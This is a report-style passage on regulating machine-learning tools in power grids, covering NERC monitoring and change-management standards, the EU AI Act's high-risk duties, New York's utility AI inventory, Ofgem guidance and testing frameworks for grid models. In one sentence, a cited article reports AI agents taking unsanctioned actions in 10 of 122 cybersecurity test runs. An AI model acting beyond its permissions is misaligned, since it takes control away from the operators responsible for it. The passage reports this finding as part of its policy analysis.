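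NERC's data would also have to distinguish relays that use machine learning from other relays. The working group already wants its reporting form to collect more detail, but it expects approval to take about two years and is considering early 2028 for a new version.

### Monitoring data, calculations and alarms

TOP-010 addresses the kinds of failure that left operators unaware in 2003. A transmission operator must set criteria for the quality of its real-time data and of the calculations that use it. It must show control-room staff when either falls short, and have a procedure for dealing with the problem. It must also have a monitor that warns staff if the alarm software fails. NERC advises that the monitor should keep working even if the alarm program stalls. A working monitor would have alerted FirstEnergy's operators soon after 2:14 p.m., almost two hours before the blackout spread.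 A companion standard sets similar requirements for reliability coordinators such as MISO.

Such problems still occur. In mid-2026, NERC (2026) published a lesson for the industry about a "SCADA failover event." SCADA is the system that collects grid measurements and sends commands, and failover is the switch to its backup.

An alarm monitor typically checks for a regular signal from the alarm program and raises a warning if the signal stops. This would work equally well for a machine-learning tool that sorts alarms, but it would detect only that the tool had stopped, not that it had put the most urgent alarm at the bottom of the list. FirstEnergy's restart at 3:08 had the same weakness, because the diagnostics checked that the programs were running but not that alarms reached the screen. A utility could also regularly give the model test alarms with known priorities, though this would check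 only the situations in the test.

The data quality requirements in TOP-010 would be easier to extend. An operator that already marks missing or implausible readings could also mark those outside the range of a model's training data, though TOP-010 does not require this. Doing so would reveal many covariate shifts but not concept shifts.

### Changes that leave the baseline untouched

Version 4 of CIP-010 requires utilities to record a baseline for their more important control systems. The baseline covers the operating system or firmware, commercial and open-source software, custom software, open network ports, and security patches. The utility must authorize any change from the baseline, update its records within 30 days, and confirm that the change has not weakened certain security controls. For the systems with the highest potential impact, the utility must normally test each change first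 and must check for unauthorized changes at least every 35 days.

*AI Change Management for Utilities*, a September 2026 article from the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, argues that a vendor can change how an AI tool behaves without changing the baseline. Depending on how the model changes, an update might alter the recommendation on an operator's screen without ever entering the utility's approval process.

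| Change | Effect on the CIP-010 baseline |
|---|---|
| The vendor releases new software containing a new model | The software version changes |
| The vendor sends a new model file for the same software | Possibly none |
| The vendor updates a model on its own servers | None |
| The model retrains itself on recent data | Probably none |
| The grid changes and the model does not | None |

An auditor might count a model file as custom software, which would bring the second change and perhaps the fourth into the baseline, but not the third. The cybersecurity standards cover only systems whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. This excludes many tools, probably including day-ahead demand forecasts.

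The argument is sound, and if anything the gap is wider than the argument implies. Even when a new version number triggers every required check, those checks cover security, so a utility could complete them all without learning that its forecasts had become worse. ERCOT's December 2022 upgrade was a known change to a new software version, and it still introduced a serious forecasting error.

Ampyx Cyber's examples come from outside the utility industry and involve AI agents exceeding their permissions. In one, the UK AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs. These examples are good reasons to restrict what an agent can reach, but none involves a model changing after an update, so they don't show how often vendors' updates cause trouble at utilities.

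The article recommends first making an inventory of every AI tool, the systems and data it connects to, and the work it influences. A utility could also keep a fixed set of past cases, including storms and holidays, and run the model on them after each update. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, the utility might not know when it is updated, so it would have to run these cases on a schedule. Different answers would show that the model had changed, but some changes might not affect the answers to these cases.

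FERC (2026) approved revised cybersecurity standards in March. They include new protections against coordinated attacks on lower-impact systems and a new definition of a control center.

### The disagreement over predictability

In her column *AI Has to be Reliable Before We Trust it with our Grid*, Knuckey (2026) raises a more basic objection to AI in control rooms than gaps in the rules, warning against "importing stochastic behavior into systems designed for determinism." She writes that reliable AI should give the same answer to the same question every time, draw on structured knowledge of the grid, admit when it does not know, and let operators trace each recommendation to its source. She quotes an engineer who finds that a popular AI assistant cites a nonexistent source about one time in ten.

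The objection combines two problems. The first is that language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Once trained, most of the forecasting models and fault detectors described earlier return the same output for the same input. They can still have the second problem, which is that nobody knows how they will respond to an input unlike those in the tests. The random forest in EvEMTBench that reported a fault in almost every window would have passed a repeatability test. Repeatability makes errors easier to investigate, but a utility should give more weight to the last two conditions, which help an operator recognize a doubtful answer.

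Conventional software is not fully predictable either, as the 2003 alarm failure showed, but engineers could find the programming error behind that failure and remove it. A learned model may give a wrong answer even when its code has no errors.

NERC's 2024 white paper on machine learning in real-time operations supports using machine learning tools as aids, with the operator making the decision. ERCOT similarly describes them as decision support that can help operators respond faster. A March 2026 presentation from Texas RE, which enforces NERC's standards in ERCOT's area, rated AI a moderate risk. Dziho (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls AI a tool, not a replacement for engineers or operators, and recommends fitting it into NERC's existing standards.

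Dziho's own demonstration shows how much an operator would have to judge. A model trained to identify points on a small network at risk of abnormal voltage was right in 38 of 45 test cases (84%). It missed five of the 21 points that were at risk, which gives a recall of 76%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 53% to 92%. The slides describe precision as the false alarm rate and recall as the missed event rate, but the figures they give are the share of alarms that were real and the share of events that the model caught, so an operator who took the labels literally would think that the model missed 76% of events.

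NERC's April 2024 filing to the Department of Energy was more favorable to automation than its white paper. NERC proposed that AI could adapt relay settings without human intervention, which would remove the operator from the decision. It also proposed that AI tools could let less experienced operators do the work of senior ones, which would weaken the operator's role as a safeguard because less experienced people are less likely to notice bad advice. NERC called its list of possible uses preliminary, and the filing's sources included a 2016 slide presentation and some AI-generated information, so it is better read as a set of possibilities than as a tested position.

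A compromise is to use AI to write the rules and have people check them before they take effect. Knuckey describes a demonstration in which a software assistant would not open a disconnector, a type of switch, because a circuit breaker had to open first. The software had extracted that rule from the utility's written procedure, and an engineer could compare it with the original. Ndusorouwa reports that EPRI is studying a tool that reads substation diagrams and develops relay settings. The result would be an ordinary relay, which existing standards already cover. This approach gives up whatever accuracy a model gains from patterns that nobody can write as a rule, but that is probably acceptable for equipment that acts without a person.

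### What NERC and FERC did in 2025 and 2026

The main formal actions on AI in these two years dealt with its electricity demand. Data centers cut their consumption by more than 1,000 megawatts in each of two events in 2025, according to the American Public Power Association, a trade group of publicly owned utilities. A sudden drop that large can disturb frequency and voltage. NERC proposed a new category of regulated organization, the "Computational Load Entity," and in March 2026 told FERC that it could develop standards in the near term. On July 16, FERC directed NERC to finalize the registration criteria and the first standards by the end of the year.

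Work on AI as an operating tool is at a much earlier stage. In June 2026, the NERC working group on protection held a brainstorming session on how AI could be used in relays. A small team is writing a short paper on the subject, which can inform utilities but will not be binding.

Turning it into a standard could take years, because the industry votes on each draft and approval normally requires a two-thirds majority. Two drafts of a revised standard on coordinating generator controls and protection received 39% and 44% approval, and a draft on relay maintenance received 35%. NERC then postponed both projects, and Ndusorouwa reported no progress on either in July 2026. FERC can shorten the process by ordering NERC to address a particular risk by a deadline, as it did for data centers.

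## Regulation and certification of machine learning in electricity

NERC's mandatory standards apply to a learned model only if it is part of equipment or systems that they already cover. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a general law that will place duties on some of the models used in electricity supply. New York State has started by requiring its utilities to list the AI they use, and Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, has published guidance. Researchers have proposed ways to test grid models and to decide how much control each one needs.

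### Safety components under the AI Act

The Act's main duties apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, these include systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* explains that these systems are classed as high-risk because a failure could endanger lives and health and disrupt social and economic activity.

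Whether a grid model is high-risk therefore depends on the meaning of "safety component." As adopted in 2024, the Act defined this as a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. For infrastructure, the Act's preamble describes it more narrowly, as a part that directly protects people, property or the infrastructure itself but is not needed for the infrastructure to function. The preamble gives water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in data centers as examples, and excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

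The European Commission issued draft guidelines in May 2026 on classifying AI systems as high-risk. A law firm's summary, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, calls the test "a narrow gateway" because a system has to meet several conditions at once, starting with the provider's intention that it be used as a safety component. The provider is the company that develops the system and supplies it under its own name. A utility is also a provider if it builds a model for its own use or puts a purchased model to a new, high-risk use. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

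The table applies the test to uses described earlier, as if all were in the EU. The answers are likely readings of the law, and a regulator could disagree with some.

| Use | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learned relay or remedial action scheme | Probably | It directly protects equipment and people |
| Model that decides when to cut power to prevent fires | Probably | Its purpose is to prevent deaths and damage |
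| Stability assessment; agent that advises on overloaded lines | Uncertain | The provider may intend it as protection or as help with routine operation |
| Ranking of cables or manholes for inspection | Probably not | It protects people only indirectly, through later inspections |
| Day-ahead demand forecast | Probably not | The grid needs it to function, and it does not directly protect anything |
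| Fast approximation of optimal power flow | Probably not | It finds a cheap dispatch, and other software checks the limits |
| Detector of cyberattacks | Probably not | The preamble excludes purely cybersecurity components |

Neural networks for optimal power flow might fall outside the EU AI Act altogether, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system exclude some models that only speed up established optimization methods.

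The line between high-risk and other systems makes sense for relays but fits forecasts poorly. During Winter Storm Elliott, forecasts that underestimated demand left operators with fewer options on a day when a shortage could have killed people. Yet a forecasting model would probably be exempt from the high-risk duties because the grid depends on it all the time. Leaving forecasts out is defensible because operators hold reserves against ordinary errors and can revise a forecast before it takes effect. But a utility would be wrong to conclude from a "not high-risk" label that a model's errors are harmless.

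### The duties and their start date

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus took effect, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the duties to December 2, 2027, for the group that includes electricity, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms. According to McCann FitzGerald, the substance of the duties otherwise stayed the same. For a learned relay, they would work roughly as follows.

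| Duty | Application to a learned relay |
|---|---|
| Risk management | The provider identifies foreseeable hazards, such as false trips in a storm, and keeps the analysis up to date |
| Data | Training and test data represent the networks where the relay will work, including those with many inverters |
| Accuracy and robustness | The provider states the relay's accuracy in its instructions and designs it to withstand errors and manipulation |
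| Human oversight | Staff can understand the relay's limits, override it and stop it |
| Logging | The relay records events automatically, and the provider and the utility keep the logs they control for at least six months |
| Monitoring after sale | The provider collects and analyzes data on how the relay performs in service |

Some of these duties fit the grid poorly. Nobody can override a relay that acts in a fraction of a second, so human oversight would have to mean choosing its settings, blocking it when it operates incorrectly and reviewing its trips afterward. Six months of logs is enough to investigate one false trip but not to compare the relay's behavior across two winters. The Act also sets no limit on missed faults or false alarms, so a provider that accurately reports a recall of 90% could still have to argue that 90% is good enough.

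The data requirement, in principle the most demanding, is that data be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. A relay's provider would have to rely largely on simulated faults and show that they resemble real ones. For models that keep learning in service, the Act also requires providers to limit feedback loops, in which a model's biased outputs shape its later inputs. This would apply to a safety model retrained on records that its own warnings had changed, for example because crews replaced every transformer it flagged.

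For electricity, the Act prescribes "internal control," in which the provider checks its own quality system and technical documents against the requirements and signs a declaration of compliance. The Act does not require an outside body to approve or certify grid models, but national authorities can inspect the documents later. The Commission has the power to require outside assessment in future.

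Providers must report serious incidents to national authorities, within two days if the incident causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A near miss, such as a false trip that the rest of the network absorbs, would usually fall below that threshold, although near misses are far more common and regulators would learn more from them about a model's weaknesses.

Systems in use before December 2027 are mostly exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. A relay installed in November 2027 could therefore run for years without an assessment. It is uncertain whether retraining alone would count as a significant design change.

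### New York's inventory and Ofgem's guidance

New York's inquiry covers much more but requires less. The state's Public Service Commission opened it on September 17, 2026, to examine AI at gas, water and electric utilities (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). Utilities must report twice a year and state whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI. According to The News International, the first filings are due within 60 days, in mid-November.

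The order, as quoted by Utility Dive, calls for "a complete inventory" of AI uses and for the utilities' policies, procedures and protocols. The commission will judge these against "commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks." The order defines AI as any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" to meet objectives set by people. This definition clearly covers demand forecasts and Con Edison's feeder ranking, both of which the EU's test would probably exclude. The order also covers local distribution, where NERC has no jurisdiction.

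The commission names risks including hallucinations, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness," which could describe a model failing under distribution shift. It also acknowledges that the extent of AI use at New York's utilities "remains unclear," so an inventory is a sensible first step. But a utility could list a failure-prediction model and attach a well-written policy without knowing the model's recall. Later filings would be more useful if they also gave, for each model, the number of real failures, missed failures and false alarms, and the date of its last retraining.

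In its May 2025 guidance on the ethical use of AI, Ofgem asks energy companies to aim for AI that is safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable. It recommends good practice in governance, risk assessment and staff skills, with more precautions where the risk is greater. The guidance creates no new legal duties, but existing license conditions and safety laws still apply. It can cover a demand forecast without a dispute over whether the forecast is a safety component. However, companies decide for themselves how much testing is proportionate, and Ofgem has no routine filing like New York's that would show what they decided.

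### GridData's framework for testing

Engineers also need a method for testing models, which accuracy requirements and inventories do not provide. GridData, a European research project that started in June 2025, adapts one from metrology, the science of measurement. A laboratory that calibrates a meter states how far the meter's readings are likely to be from the true value. *A Test and Validation Framework for Grid Data Analytics* (Kok, van den Brom et al., 2026) outlines how to do something similar for software that analyzes grid data. The project covers congestion forecasting and the detection of frequency events, oscillations, power-quality disturbances and equipment faults.

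Their most detailed example is congestion forecasting. A local network operator predicts the load at a point on the grid for every 15 minutes of the next day to see whether cables or transformers will be overloaded. The model learned from three months of load readings, along with forecasts of about ten weather variables, typical customer profiles and day-ahead electricity prices.

The metrological method starts with the uncertainty of each input and works out its effect on the prediction. If the prediction is a function f of inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, and their errors are independent, the standard formula is

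u(prediction)² = Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² · u(xᵢ)²

where u is the standard uncertainty and ∂f/∂xᵢ is how much the prediction changes per unit of input i. Suppose the predicted load rises by 0.8 megawatts for each degree the temperature falls, and the temperature forecast has an uncertainty of 1.5 degrees. That contributes 1.2 megawatts. If uncertain sunshine contributes another 0.9, the total is 1.5 megawatts, so a forecast of 18 megawatts has a 95% range of about 15 to 21. A transformer limited to 20 megawatts might then be overloaded, although the central forecast looks safe.

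If cold and cloud always occurred together and both raised the load, the total would be 2.1 megawatts instead of 1.5. Kok and colleagues therefore require the calculation to include correlations between inputs. If a model responds too unevenly to its inputs for the formula to work, the tester can run it many times on randomly varied inputs and measure the spread of its predictions.

This calculation covers only the model's inputs. Kok and colleagues add expert judgment to catch other influences, including snow that was absent from the training data, desert dust, grid maintenance, a new solar farm and a televised sports match. Expert judgment is less exact than the formula but probably more important, because the largest errors in 2020 came from an influence that was not an input to any forecasting model.

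Testers can also check how often the true load falls within the stated range, which should be 95% of the time for a 95% range. A year has 35,040 quarter-hours, so a model can miss on 1,752 of them and still pass this check. If the network is congested for only 500 quarter-hours a year, the range could be wrong in all of them and the model would still pass. Breaking the results down by season, weather, time of day and type of location, as the framework recommends, would make such a failure much easier to find.

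To address distribution shift, the framework calls for continuously comparing new inputs with the training data. If forecast winds are stronger than any in the training data, the model has no data from which to predict whether wind farms will produce a lot of power or shut down for safety. Even correcting a sensor that has always read 5% too high may worsen the performance of a model trained on its old readings.

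After an operator prevents an overload, the training data also needs to be corrected with an estimate of what the load would have been. Kok and colleagues warn that without this estimate, a model could stop predicting overloads until one damages equipment. Preventive replacement caused the same problem in failure prediction, but here engineers may be able to estimate the load they prevented from the size of the action they took.

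Explainability methods estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction, which helps engineers spot a model that relies on physically irrelevant inputs. Kok and colleagues also consider interpretable models such as random forests less prone to wild errors than deep neural networks. The random forest's failure in EvEMTBench is a reason to doubt that this holds generally, so interpretable models still need to be tested under distribution shift.

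The framework is still a draft that lists what to examine but sets no pass marks. The first comparison used two forecasting models and data from five types of location, including solar parks and substations. The models had about the same average error, but one gave better probability forecasts. Kok and colleagues present these results as an illustration because the calculations were not final. The project expects to apply the framework in full and publish its test reports by May 2028, about five months after the duties under EU law begin.

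Kok and colleagues suggest that the AI Act may require an independent party to validate software used to operate the grid, and that national metrology institutes could do this. Kok works at the Dutch institute, VSL, which would be a candidate and so could benefit from such a requirement. Under the current rules, the provider can assess its own software. Outside validation would still be worth having for a learned relay, because the company selling it has a reason to choose favorable tests.

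### Grading uses by consequence

Applying all ten parts of GridData's framework to every model would be expensive. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research center, suggests setting how strictly each use is controlled according to what would happen if the model were wrong. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey et al., 2025) places customer energy reports at the low end, where a utility can tolerate more automation. Autonomous protection is at the high end and may need a hybrid design with a conventional fallback and manual control.

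Between these extremes, both the type and the size of the harm change. A billing or customer-service tool poses little risk to the grid but may expose personal data. A planning model can affect reliability and cost for years, while a model used in operations has to produce a correct result in the time available. Stewart and colleagues also distinguish models that a utility builds, models inside products it buys, and models inside devices such as smart meters. Small utilities mostly buy rather than build, and they often lack the bargaining power to make a supplier change its product.

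Grading by consequence handles demand forecasts better than the EU's definition does. The same forecasting software could receive one grade when used to schedule a few batteries and another when used to decide whether to call every available plant before a storm. The weakness is that someone has to foresee the consequence. An assessor might easily have given FirstEnergy's alarm software a low grade in 2003 because it took no action on the grid.

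Stewart and colleagues also propose that automated decisions should always prefer a temporary loss of power to a wildfire, severe injury or death. This rule is reasonable for a single emergency but incomplete as an instruction to a model, because almost any windy day carries some chance of a fire, and outages can also kill people who depend on medical equipment. The model would still need a probability of fire above which it should cut power.

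One of the risks they list is the lack of a standardized way to test whether AI is safe to use on the grid under all scenarios, which they say makes certification difficult. GridData could supply part of a standard method. No method will cover every scenario, so a certificate would have to state the conditions under which it applies.

### Certifying a model that changes

Kok and colleagues argue that nobody can validate a congestion forecast "once and for all." A test of one version on one set of inputs is weak evidence of how the next version will perform, or how the same version will perform after the grid has changed. The argument for approval before use is that monitoring finds a dangerous model only after it has started making mistakes, and a relay's first mistake may cause a blackout.

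Under the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. But if a system keeps learning in service, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. For example, a provider might specify that it will retrain a model every week on the latest three years of data, keep the same inputs and structure, and release a new version only if it passes a fixed set of tests. The first assessment would then cover this procedure and the future versions it produces.

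This is better than freezing the model or reassessing it every week, but how well it protects the grid depends on the tests. Suppose each new version must handle 300 fresh cases without a failure. A version that fails on 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing. If one in ten weekly versions is that bad, a bad one will enter service about once every four years, and only monitoring can then catch it.

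Planned retraining also does not address a grid that changes while the model stays the same. The original test results may no longer apply, but no new assessment is due because the provider has not modified the model. New York's reports would be slow to reveal this. A regulator reading reports twice a year might have learned of the French forecasting errors of 2020 months after they began. Regular reports are better suited to slow changes, such as a utility's growing reliance on one vendor.

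Continuous monitoring works much faster when outcomes are known quickly. An operator can compare a demand forecast with actual demand every hour, so a good monitor is probably more useful than a certificate. A relay rarely encounters a real fault, so its validation has to rely more on testing before installation, and any retraining should trigger a full repeat of the tests.

Monitoring also requires records of what each model did, but the AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems. The Act makes the provider mainly responsible for monitoring, although the utility is usually the one that learns whether a warning was right. It also requires users to monitor a system's operation and report relevant information to the provider. A small utility with a purchased model may have neither the staff to do this well nor the leverage to find out what the provider does with the information.
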